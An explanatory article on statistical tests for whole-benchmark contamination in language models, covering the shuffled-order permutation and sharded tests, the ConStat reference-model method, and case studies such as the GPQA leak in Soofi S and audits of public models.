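# Statistical tests for whole-benchmark contamination, and why they cannot say which examples to remove

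## What do benchmark maintainers need to know about contamination?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, called its training data. Its score is the share of the benchmark's questions it answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and other people use them to rank and choose models. Using the scores this way assumes that the questions were not in the training data. If they were, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

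Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. An item is one example from a benchmark, usually a question with its answer. An item is seen if it was in the tested model's training data and unseen otherwise. Maintainers, the people who publish a benchmark and keep it usable, can use several statistical tests, called dataset-level tests, that each give one result for the whole benchmark. Many maintainers would also like a list of the seen items so that they can delete them, but that list is much harder to get.

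### How test questions reach training data

Most benchmarks are on the public web, and so is much of the text that developers train models on. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways benchmark material gets into training data. A web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that repeat its questions. Developers may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, selected set of texts) on question-and-answer collections that contain benchmark-like items. Some people also include test items deliberately to climb a leaderboard.

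There are many documented cases of contamination. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiled 566 entries from 23 contributors on 91 datasets. The affected text collections came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the code-hosting site GitHub. Contributors reported the cases they had looked for, so the database shows that contamination happens often but does not give a rate.

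Contamination can also happen to developers who try to avoid it. The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, disclosed such an accident in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They meant to train on reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, has no training portion, but its whole test set is stored on the hosting site Hugging Face under the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so reworded test questions went into the training data, in English and in machine-translated German.

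The accidental contamination was not apparent from the scores. During the late phase of training that the developers were tracking, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points. Outsiders found the test questions by reading the published training data. Project members said this was possible only because the data was open, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The developers then withdrew their GPQA scores and removed the questions from the training set.

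### Verbatim copies, paraphrases and leaked answers

A verbatim copy reproduces the item word for word. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, sitting there verbatim. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

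Training data can include paraphrases of test items, which have the same content in different words. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list into a single list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job with different names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and by that definition every MBPP problem has at least one. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. That definition is broad, though. Flattening a list is an ordinary exercise, and some of these matches could fairly be called learning to program rather than contamination.

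A model can learn the answer to a benchmark question from text that doesn't include the question. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems drawn from public code repositories. One concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its hidden tests depend on a parameter named "edit_only" that the problem statement does not explicitly require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning, along with the approximate Django version that introduced it. Django's public release notes contain this information, so a model could learn it without seeing the benchmark.

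What counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, include any leak that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one item. Under that rule, an answer can count even without its question, but a question without its answer generally does not. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether part of an item is enough, and whether one appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a model any unfair advantage. Two careful people can therefore examine the same training data and report different numbers of seen items. The form of the leak also affects the tests, because one that depends on the exact published text can miss a paraphrase completely.

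### Three questions and the decisions they serve

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model saw 100 of them in training. The model solves 60% of the unseen items and 90% of the seen ones. It gets 540 + 90 = 630 items right and scores 63%. Without the exposure it would have solved 60% of everything and scored 60%. The inflation is the share of seen items multiplied by the lift that exposure gives on them:

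0.10 × (90 − 60) = 3 percentage points.

A maintainer can ask three things about this model, and each serves a different decision.

| Question | Decision | Form of the answer | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model see any of the benchmark? | Whether to distrust the score | One yes or no | Yes |
| How far did exposure inflate the score? | How to correct the score | One number | 3 points |
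| Which items did the model see? | Which items to remove | One answer per item | 100 named items, and 900 cleared |

Distrust needs the least information. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Every model it had probed could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the reference fix or specific wording from the problem statement. OpenAI did not have to establish how many of the 500 problems each model had seen. (It had a second reason too: of 138 hard problems that its reviewers audited, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.)

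To correct a score, maintainers need to know how much exposure inflated it, which is a different quantity from the exposure itself. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the relationship between the two experimentally. He generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options, and made the right option depend on an arbitrary pairing that nobody could work out from the task. He then trained two versions of each model, giving one the pairings for half of the tasks and the other the pairings for the rest, so that every task had a result with exposure and one without.

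Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task, and a gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. But the exposed versions answered only 28% to 36% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the training data repeated each pairing many times. These tasks are artificial, and the sizes of the gains would not carry over to a real benchmark. The experiment rules out a standard deduction per seen item, because the same kind of exposure raised accuracy more than three times as much in one setting as in another.

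Maintainers also cannot tell from the inflation how many items the model saw. If the model in the example had seen 300 items and gained 10 points on each, its score would again be 3 points too high.

To remove contaminated items, a maintainer needs the third answer for each of the 1,000 items. Deleting an unseen item by mistake loses a sound question, and keeping a seen one leaves some of the inflation in the score. A correct list would settle the other two questions in the example. The maintainer would delete the 100 seen items, score the model on the remaining 900 and get 60%. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues estimate inflation this way, by subtracting the score on the part that looks clean from the score on the full benchmark. The list can't be worked out from the other two answers, because neither "yes" nor "3 points" identifies any particular item.

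A maintainer could delete every seen item and still have an inflated score, because training on some items can also raise accuracy on others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 points on the unseen half.

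### Log probabilities, p-values and power

Many of the tests start from a log probability. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the model's probability for the whole text. If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the answer's probability is 0.18. The product becomes very small for long texts (200 tokens at 0.5 each give sixty zeros after the decimal point), so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The four-token answer has a log probability of about −1.7, the natural logarithm of 0.18. Log probabilities are never above zero, and the closer one is to zero, the better the model predicts the text.

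Training raises the log probability a model assigns to the text in its training data, so a high log probability is some evidence that the model was trained on an item. This evidence is weak for any single item, because predictable sentences get high log probabilities whether or not the model was trained on them. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) point out in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that this often makes single-example tests too noisy to be useful. Dataset-level tests combine evidence from many items.

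A statistical test for contamination tries to reject a null hypothesis, in this case the claim that the benchmark did not influence the model. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as the evidence observed if the null hypothesis is true.

In the 1,000-item example, if a maintainer somehow knew that the model would solve 60% of such items without contamination, luck would still typically move the score by about 1.5 points in either direction. Luck alone would produce a score of 63% or higher about 3 times in 100, so a score of 63% would have a p-value of about 0.03. A common rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, although Zarzecki and colleagues used a looser limit of 0.1.

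A p-value is calculated by assuming that the benchmark is clean, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the benchmark has a 3% chance of being clean. The limit set on the p-value controls the rate of false alarms. With a limit of 0.05, a valid test will wrongly flag about five of every 100 uncontaminated models.

Power is the probability that a test detects contamination when it exists. With the limit at 0.05, the maintainer in the example would reject the null hypothesis at 626 correct answers or more. The contaminated model averages 630, but its score also varies by chance, and it reaches 626 only about 62% of the time. If it had seen 50 items instead of 100, the power would drop to about 25%. When power is that low, failing to reject the null hypothesis is only weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

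This maintainer knew the 60%, which nobody knows in practice. Each dataset-level test needs some other baseline for how the model would have behaved without training on the benchmark, and the test's reliability depends on that baseline.

### From searching the data to testing the model

Developers can, in principle, search their training data for benchmark questions instead of inferring contamination from a statistical test. OpenAI did this for its large language model GPT-3, as described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The company had tried to remove benchmark questions before training, but a bug left some of the overlaps in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. It therefore searched the training data and made a "clean" subset of each benchmark, dropping roughly every item that shared a run of 13 words with that data. It then compared the model's score on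 the clean subset with its score on the full set.

The score barely changed on most benchmarks, although the search had flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. The developers gave a warning that still applies to this method. The clean items might be easier or harder than the rest, and that difference could hide real score inflation.

Outsiders can seldom repeat this search because developers usually keep their training data private. *Excess Separability* (2026) says this is why methods that work without the data now dominate. Even when the data is open, searching it takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of the text from its first and largest stage of training. Converting even that much into a searchable form took eight high-end processors about two days.

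Zarzecki and colleagues still regard openly documented training data as the most reliable basis for any claim about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. For a closed model, a maintainer can examine only the model's behaviour. Some tests check whether the model assigns a higher log probability to the benchmark items in their published order than in other orders. Others check for a score that other models' results cannot explain, or combine many faint signs of exposure.

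## How can the order of test questions reveal training on them?

The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model cannot predict it without having trained on the file. A model that has trained on the file may have learned to predict the start of question 18 from the text of question 17, just as it learns to continue any other text. It will then assign a higher log probability to the questions in their published order than to the same questions shuffled.

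*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this difference. The test needs the benchmark file and the model's log probabilities, but not the training data or another model for comparison. The paper calls the order in the public file the canonical order.

### What exchangeability means

A benchmark with three items, A, B and C, has six possible orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The items are exchangeable if each order was equally likely to become the published one, with a probability of 1/6. Drawing the items out of a hat makes them exchangeable, but sorting them by length does not, because it allows only one order. The definition is the same for n items, which have n! possible orders. Items drawn independently from a single source are always exchangeable.

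Exchangeability therefore depends on how somebody made the file, and an auditor can't confirm it just by reading the file.

Suppose that a model with no exposure to the three items assigns these log probabilities:

| Order | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −41 | −43 | −40 | −44 | −42 | −45 |

This model assigns its highest log probability to the order BAC, perhaps because B introduces a name that comes up again in A. This does no harm, because the maintainer drew the published order from the hat without any reference to the model. The published order has a 1 in 6 chance of being BAC and the same chance of being any of the others. If an auditor shuffles the items again, each of the six log probabilities is again equally likely. For a model with no exposure, the log probability of the published order therefore has the same distribution as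 that of a random shuffle.

### The proof

The null hypothesis is that the model and the dataset are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Oren and colleagues treat the model as random because the texts its developers collected depended partly on chance. In what follows, θ is the model, X is the items in their published order, and X′ is the same items after a fresh random shuffle.

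1. By exchangeability, X and X′ have the same distribution: any given sequence of items is as likely to turn up as X as it is to turn up as X′.
2. Under the null hypothesis θ is independent of X. It is also independent of X′, because the auditor's shuffle had no influence on training. The pair (θ, X) therefore has the same distribution as the pair (θ, X′).
3. The auditor gets a log probability from either pair by the same fixed rule, which is to run the model on the text. Applying one rule to two pairs with the same distribution gives two numbers with the same distribution.

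So shuffling leaves the distribution of the log probability unchanged. This doesn't depend on the model's size, quality or design, so Oren and colleagues can guarantee a limit on false alarms for a model they know nothing about.

### The permutation test

The simplest version of the test compares the canonical order with m random shuffles. Under the null hypothesis the m + 1 log probabilities are interchangeable, so the canonical one is equally likely to have any rank from first to last. If h of the shuffles score higher than the canonical order, the p-value is

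p = (h + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, 3 of which score higher, p = 4/100 = 0.04.

The added one counts the canonical order itself among the orders being compared. Without it, an auditor whose canonical order beat all 99 shuffles would report a p-value of zero instead of 0.01, and no finite number of shuffles can justify a p-value of zero. With m shuffles, the corrected p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1).

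This floor is a problem for anyone who tests many models on many benchmarks. Some low p-values will occur by chance, so only very small ones are convincing. Smaller p-values require more shuffles, and each shuffle means running the whole benchmark through the model again. A p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would take about fifty billion shuffles.

Some shuffles score well for reasons unrelated to training. For example, a shuffle may put two near-identical items side by side, which makes the second easy to predict. The canonical order has to beat nearly all the shuffles to get a low p-value, so a few such shuffles can keep the p-value high even when the model did train on the file.

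### The sharded test

Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the canonical order with the average shuffle:

1. Cut the file into r contiguous shards, which are runs of neighbouring items. A file of 1,000 items and 50 shards has 20 items in each.
2. Compute the log probability of each shard in canonical order.
3. Shuffle the items within the shard many times, compute the log probability each time, and take the mean.
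4. Subtract this mean from the canonical log probability. The result is the shard's difference, s.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on whether the average of the r differences is above zero.

The shards have to be contiguous because a model that remembers the order remembers which item follows which. Under the null hypothesis each difference averages out to zero, by the proof above. The t-test compares the observed average with the amount by which the differences vary from shard to shard:

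t = mean of s / (standard deviation of s / √r).

Suppose 50 shards have an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The denominator of t is 2.0/√50, or about 0.28, so t is about 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. The test is one-sided because only a higher log probability for the canonical order counts as evidence of training.

The t-test can detect a small advantage that recurs across many shards, even if no single shard stands out, and its p-value has no fixed minimum. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the permutation test, which limits false alarms for a benchmark of any size. The t-test's false alarm rate only approaches the chosen limit as the number of shards grows, and the proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one source, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

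The settings turned out not to matter very much. Oren and colleagues got the best detection with 10 to 20 shards. With fewer than 10 there is too little data for a t-test, and with many more each shard holds too few items to show an order. Beyond about 25 shuffles per shard they gained little. (A permutation test with 25 shuffles could never report a p-value below 0.038.)

### Planting ten test sets in a model's training data

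To find out how much exposure the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, nearly all from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items, and included between 1 and 100 copies of each. The copies made up about 0.1% of the training data in total. They shuffled each test set once before adding it, so its items were exchangeable regardless of their original order.

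They then ran the permutation test with 100 shuffles, and the sharded test with 50 shards and about 50 shuffles of each:

| Planted test set | Copies | Permutation p-value | Sharded p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
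| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 10 | 0.009 | effectively 0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) and three MMLU subjects | 50–100 | 0.009 | effectively 0 |

Neither test detected a set that had appeared once, but both detected all seven sets that had appeared ten times or more. The permutation test gave each of those seven a p-value of 0.009, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles, so it could not distinguish strong evidence from overwhelming evidence.

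To study the range between 1 and 10 copies, they trained another model with test sets planted 1, 2, 4 and 7 times. They began to detect some sets at 2 copies, and put the threshold for reliable detection at about 4. That threshold is a rough estimate because they had only two test sets at each number of copies.

It may not carry over to commercial models either. They are much larger, and larger models memorise more, which should make detection easier. But they also train on far more text, so a few copies of a benchmark make up a much smaller share of it. This experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

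Missing a test set that appears only once in the training data may not matter to a maintainer who cares only about inflated scores, since Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which one copy barely changed a model's benchmark score. They still considered detection at one copy an important open problem, and released their models and planted test sets so that others could work on it. The release is also useful beyond the order test, because most of the planted sets were random samples from larger ones, which leaves comparable items that the model never saw. *Excess Separability* lists these models as an existing example of random assignment to training.

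### Auditing public models

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks. They used 50 shards with 250 shuffles per shard, and kept only the first 5,000 items of longer files. Testing 65 files on a model with 7 billion parameters took less than a day.

They found little evidence of contamination. Outside MMLU, which needed special treatment, the only p-value below 0.05 was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (p = 0.001).

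The p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because it is the lowest of 28 results, one for each pairing of a model with one of the seven other benchmarks. The more tests an auditor runs, the lower the lowest p-value will tend to be by luck. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.028. Oren and colleagues had also run tests while developing the method and could not say how many of them to count. If the right total is 50, the corrected value is 0.05. They described the result as right at the boundary of significance and presented the audit as a promising first step, not as proof against any particular model.

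The other models' high p-values are strong evidence against contamination only if the test has high power. Oren and colleagues estimated the power from their planted test sets and concluded that the public models were unlikely to have seen most of these benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that LLaMA2-7B memorises order about as well as a much smaller model trained almost entirely on Wikipedia. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) recommend that auditors measure power on items that the audited model has and has not seen, but outsiders can rarely do this.

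### When the file was never in random order

The limit on false alarms holds only if the benchmark's items are exchangeable, and in many real benchmarks they aren't. Some benchmarks number their items, sort them by topic, or put several questions about one passage in a row. Any competent model will predict the second question about a passage better when the first comes just before it. Shuffling separates the two questions, so the log probability drops and the test produces a low p-value even for a model that never trained on the file.

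MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, each in its own file, shows how large this effect can be. Oren and colleagues ran the sharded test on these files with five models, two of which were negative controls that could not have trained on the benchmark. GPT-2 XL is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM trained only on biomedical papers. On high-school world history, the p-values for all five models, including the controls, were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, probably because MMLU's history questions often come in runs that quote the same document.

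They set aside 14 files on which either control gave a significant result, and combined the p-values of the other 43 into one for each model. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.011 for Mistral-7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B. The LLaMA2 result agrees with the mild MMLU contamination that the model's developers had reported.

Oren and colleagues called these values heuristic evidence, because the filter voids the guarantee. With 57 files, two control models and a cutoff of 0.05 (which fits the p-values they published), the filter would remove five or six sound files by chance. It could also keep a file with a pattern that a better model could detect but GPT-2 and BioMedLM could not.

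BioMedLM's p-values on the other seven benchmarks were all at least 0.236, which is reassuring about Mistral's result on ARC-Easy. But the same worry applies to these results, because BioMedLM is worse than Mistral at predicting general text.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found that the conclusion of an order test can depend on which model is used as a control. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the test gave a p-value of 0.002 for LLaVA-OneVision. But it gave 0.0016 for BLIP-2, a general model with no known training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues attributed both low p-values to the file, which groups questions by source slide. Another general model, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.0 on the same file. If they had used only InstructBLIP as a control, they would have mistaken LLaVA-OneVision's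 low p-value for evidence that it had trained on PathVQA.

They do treat a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, as contaminated, because five models gave p-values below 0.003 there while BLIP-2 gave 1.0. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Xu and colleagues scored each item separately and then permuted the saved scores. No model read one item after another, so the scores can't reveal whether a model memorized the order. They can show only that easy items sit close together in the file or follow some other pattern. BLIP-2 may also be a poor control here. When Xu and colleagues sorted the items by answer length, which creates an obvious pattern, the test gave significant results for the same five models but still not for BLIP-2.

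### Forty-five positives out of forty-nine

The order test's largest set of apparent contamination findings comes from multilingual benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reported significant results for several of them, including PAWS-X, XCOPA and XQuAD, in instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) tested seven newer models on seven benchmarks. They took 5,000 items from each benchmark, spread evenly over its languages, and used 48 shards and 768 shuffles per shard. The audit took about 15 days on eight high-end processors. Using a strict significance threshold of 0.0013, they classified 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs as contaminated.

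That may be true of many of these pairs. The benchmarks were public, and the models trained on large collections of web text. But Ahuja and colleagues reported no negative control and no check that the items were exchangeable, which there is good reason to doubt. XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, and FLORES, a translation benchmark, takes runs of consecutive sentences from the same article. If the tested files kept these together, even an uncontaminated model would fail the test.

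XNLI and XStoryCloze passed the test for all three earlier models that Ahuja and colleagues used for comparison, but failed for all seven newer ones. This favours real contamination, because a pattern in the file should have affected the earlier models too, although newer models are also better at exploiting context. Each base model also got the same verdicts as its instruction-tuned version, and Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the contamination had happened in the first stage of training. A grouped file would produce the same match, so the agreement does not help to decide between contamination and a pattern in the file. Testing one capable model older than the benchmarks would have helped much more.

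### What the test misses

The order test can detect training only if the training data preserved the order of the items. The proof also holds for a model that is independent of that order, even if the model has learned every item.

Suppose a developer splits a benchmark into separate question-and-answer pairs and mixes them at random with a million others before fine-tuning. The model may learn all the answers and score much higher, but its training data doesn't favor the benchmark's canonical order over any other. The test will therefore flag this model no more often than a clean one. A developer who wanted to cheat could evade the test in the same way by shuffling the file.

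The test also depends on the exact published wording, so it would probably have missed the reworded and translated GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data. Oren and colleagues note that it can also miss training on a benchmark's sources, such as the Wikipedia articles behind a set of reading questions or the professional exams behind parts of MMLU. They designed the test for cases where a whole file is accidentally included in the training data, so it is fair to assume that the text appears verbatim and in its original order.

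A positive result applies to the file, or part of a file, that the auditor tested. It can't identify individual items, because a single item has only one order.

### Publishing benchmarks in random order

Maintainers can remove the doubt about exchangeability with almost no effort. Oren and colleagues urge them to shuffle a benchmark at random before publishing it and to announce that they have done so. The shuffle makes every order equally likely even when items share a passage or repeat each other, and the permutation test requires nothing else.

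The maintainer has to shuffle the questions before the benchmark's first release. If a maintainer shuffles a benchmark that has been public for years, the copies already on the web stay in the old order, and models trained on them learned that order. An auditor could use the new order only to detect training on the new file.

### Which models still give out log probabilities?

The order test needs a model's log probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, and all the models in the audits above have them. For a closed model, an auditor can run the test only if the developer's interface returns these log probabilities.

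OpenAI's interface does not offer this. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the service, the log probability option covers the tokens that the model writes in reply. For the newest models even that option has mostly gone. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use it only with the model's reasoning turned off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.)

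Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log probability fields as "Ignored". Google used to return log probabilities for a model's output, as its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The reply was that their removal was intentional for all Gemini 3 models.

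Where an interface does return log probabilities for output, an auditor could try to rebuild the missing numbers one token at a time, by sending the text so far and looking up the true next token among the alternatives listed for the model's reply. But Google's feature listed at most 20 alternatives, so it would have given no value for any less likely token. The method also takes too many requests to be practical. The planted copy of BoolQ had about 110,000 tokens, so scoring it in its canonical order and 51 shuffled ones would take more than five million requests.

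Outsiders therefore can't use these interfaces to run the order test on OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models, on Claude or on Gemini 3. They can still give any of these models the benchmark's questions and count the correct answers.

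## How can other models reveal an inflated score?

An auditor can use other models' scores to estimate what a model would have scored without contamination.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) give the audited model a second set of questions, the reference benchmark, which resembles the original. They give both sets to other models, the reference models, to learn how scores on the two sets normally relate. The test flags the audited model if it does much better on the original than its score on the reference benchmark predicts. The test needs only scores, so an outsider can run it on a closed model.

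### Defining contamination by its effect

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect, not by what was in the training data. They call a model contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and the advantage does not carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause.

A model can be contaminated under one definition but not the other. If it trained on every benchmark item but its score didn't improve as a result, it is contaminated only under the usual definition. If a developer instead trains hundreds of versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score, that score is probably inflated even if no version trained on the items. This counts as contamination only under the effect-based definition.

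Dekoninck and colleagues argue that people use benchmarks to predict how well a model will do a task, so what matters is whether the score is misleading. Their definition also makes cheating harder. A developer can evade the order test by shuffling or rewording the file, but could evade a test that uses new questions only by making the model better at them, which is a real improvement.

A positive ConStat result doesn't establish that the model was trained on any of the benchmark's items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, describes ConStat as statistical rather than causal and notes that it needs a defensible reference.

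### Why not just subtract the two scores?

The simplest check is to test the model on the original benchmark and a similar one, then subtract one score from the other. Researchers did roughly this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by writing a new set in the same style called GSM1k. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) recount in *CleanScore*. But Dekoninck and colleagues point out that slight differences between the two sets may explain part of the drop.

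A simulation shows how badly subtraction can fail. Each simulated item has a difficulty x and each model a quality m, and the model answers correctly with probability exp(−x/m), capped at 1. The original benchmark was easier than the reference benchmark, and the tested model had the same quality on both. With these settings, the uncontaminated model would solve about 69% of the original items and 46% of the reference items, and a test based on subtraction wrongly flagged it as contaminated because of this gap.

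Subtracting the average difference in difficulty between the benchmarks doesn't work, because the difference depends on how good the model is. Very weak and very strong models score about the same on both benchmarks, since they fail or pass nearly everything, while a model in between may score 20 points higher on one than on the other. Dekoninck and colleagues also tried rescaling the scores by the reference models' mean and standard deviation. That assumes a straight-line relationship between scores on the two benchmarks, and it produced false alarms when the relationship was curved.

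### Predicting a score from percentiles

ConStat matches scores by percentile. Call the original benchmark D and the reference benchmark Dref. The prediction is

H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_Dref.

F_Dref turns a score on the reference benchmark into a percentile, the share of reference models with that score or a lower one. F_D⁻¹ turns that percentile into a score on the original benchmark. The circle means "apply the right-hand function first". A model that ranks in the middle on one benchmark should also rank in the middle on the other.

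Suppose there are five reference models:

| Reference model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the reference benchmark | 30% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Score on the original benchmark | 15% | 33% | 25% | 45% | 70% |

An audited model scores 55% on the reference benchmark. Three of the five reference models scored 55% or less, so the audited model is at the 60th percentile. The third-lowest score on the original benchmark is 33%, so H predicts 33%.

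Model 3 also scored 55% on the reference benchmark but only 25% on the original. This mismatch doesn't matter in ConStat, which pairs the third-lowest score on one benchmark with the third-lowest on the other, regardless of which model each came from. The alternative is to fit a curve through each model's own pair of scores. Random variation in the reference scores then flattens the curve, so the predictions for strong models are too low and their scores can look inflated even without contamination. In the simulations, this alternative gave unreliable p-values.

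With only a few models, H is a staircase. An audited model with 54% instead of 55% would have a prediction of 25%. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore draw a smooth curve through the paired scores, called a smoothing spline. If x_k and y_k are the k-th lowest scores on the reference and original benchmarks, the spline is the curve H that minimises

Σ (y_k − H(x_k))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx.

The sum measures how far the curve is from the points, and the integral measures how sharply the curve bends. λ sets the balance between them. Dekoninck and colleagues choose λ with a form of cross-validation, which checks how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit. They also add an imaginary model that guesses at random, which can't be contaminated and fixes the low end of the curve.

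The contamination effect, δ, is the audited model's actual score on the original benchmark minus the predicted one:

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_Dref(M)).

In the paper's illustration, two models both score 72% on the original benchmark. The first scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts that a model with that score would get 37% on the original, so δ is 72 − 37 = 35 points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would give only 12 points, because the original benchmark is much harder for models at this level. The second model scores higher on the reference benchmark, so its predicted score on the original is also higher, at about 68%. In the conference version, Dekoninck and colleagues report a δ of 4.1 points for the second model, with a p-value of 0.30, compared with 0.0001 for the first.

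This δ is the inflation of the whole score that a maintainer would want to subtract, and it can't be divided among the items.

### Turning the gap into a p-value

The null hypothesis is that the actual score exceeds the predicted score by at most a tolerated amount, which auditors can choose. Dekoninck and colleagues set it to zero.

A positive δ can arise by luck in two ways. The benchmarks contain a limited number of items, and the audited model may have happened to do well on those in the original. A different choice of reference models would also have given a different curve. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate both kinds of luck with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data they already have:

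1. Draw a new group of reference models from the existing group, allowing repeats.
2. Draw new sets of benchmark items in the same way.
3. Recalculate the scores, refit the curve and recalculate δ.
4. Repeat many times.

The resampled values of δ vary around the original estimate roughly as the estimate varies around the true effect. Suppose the estimate is 4 points. If the true effect were zero, the estimate would be 4 points too high. The chance of an error that large is about the share of resampled values at least 4 points above the estimate, or 8 or higher. If that share is 3%, the p-value is 0.03.

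The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the effect. If the estimate is 4 points and 95% of the resampled values are below 7, the estimate is unlikely to be more than 3 points too high, so the 95% lower bound is 4 − 3 = 1 point.

Resampling the models as well as the items was essential. When Dekoninck and colleagues resampled only the items in a simulation with varied reference models, the p-values for an uncontaminated model were far too often close to 0 or 1.

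### Three reference benchmarks

The result depends on what the reference benchmark contains. Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds and give a name to what each detects:

| Reference benchmark | How they obtained it | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | GPT-4-Turbo reworded each question, including any answer options | The advantage depends on the exact wording ("syntax-specific") |
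| New synthetic items | GPT-4-Turbo wrote about 1,000 new items from examples | The advantage does not extend to new questions of the same kind ("sample-specific") |
| Another benchmark for the same task | For example, MathQA for GSM8K | The advantage does not extend to other tests of the skill ("benchmark-specific") |

Rephrased items are the easiest to make, but they can hide most of the inflation. A model that has learned the answer to a question can often still give it when the question is reworded, which inflates its score on the rephrased benchmark too and shrinks the gap between the two scores.

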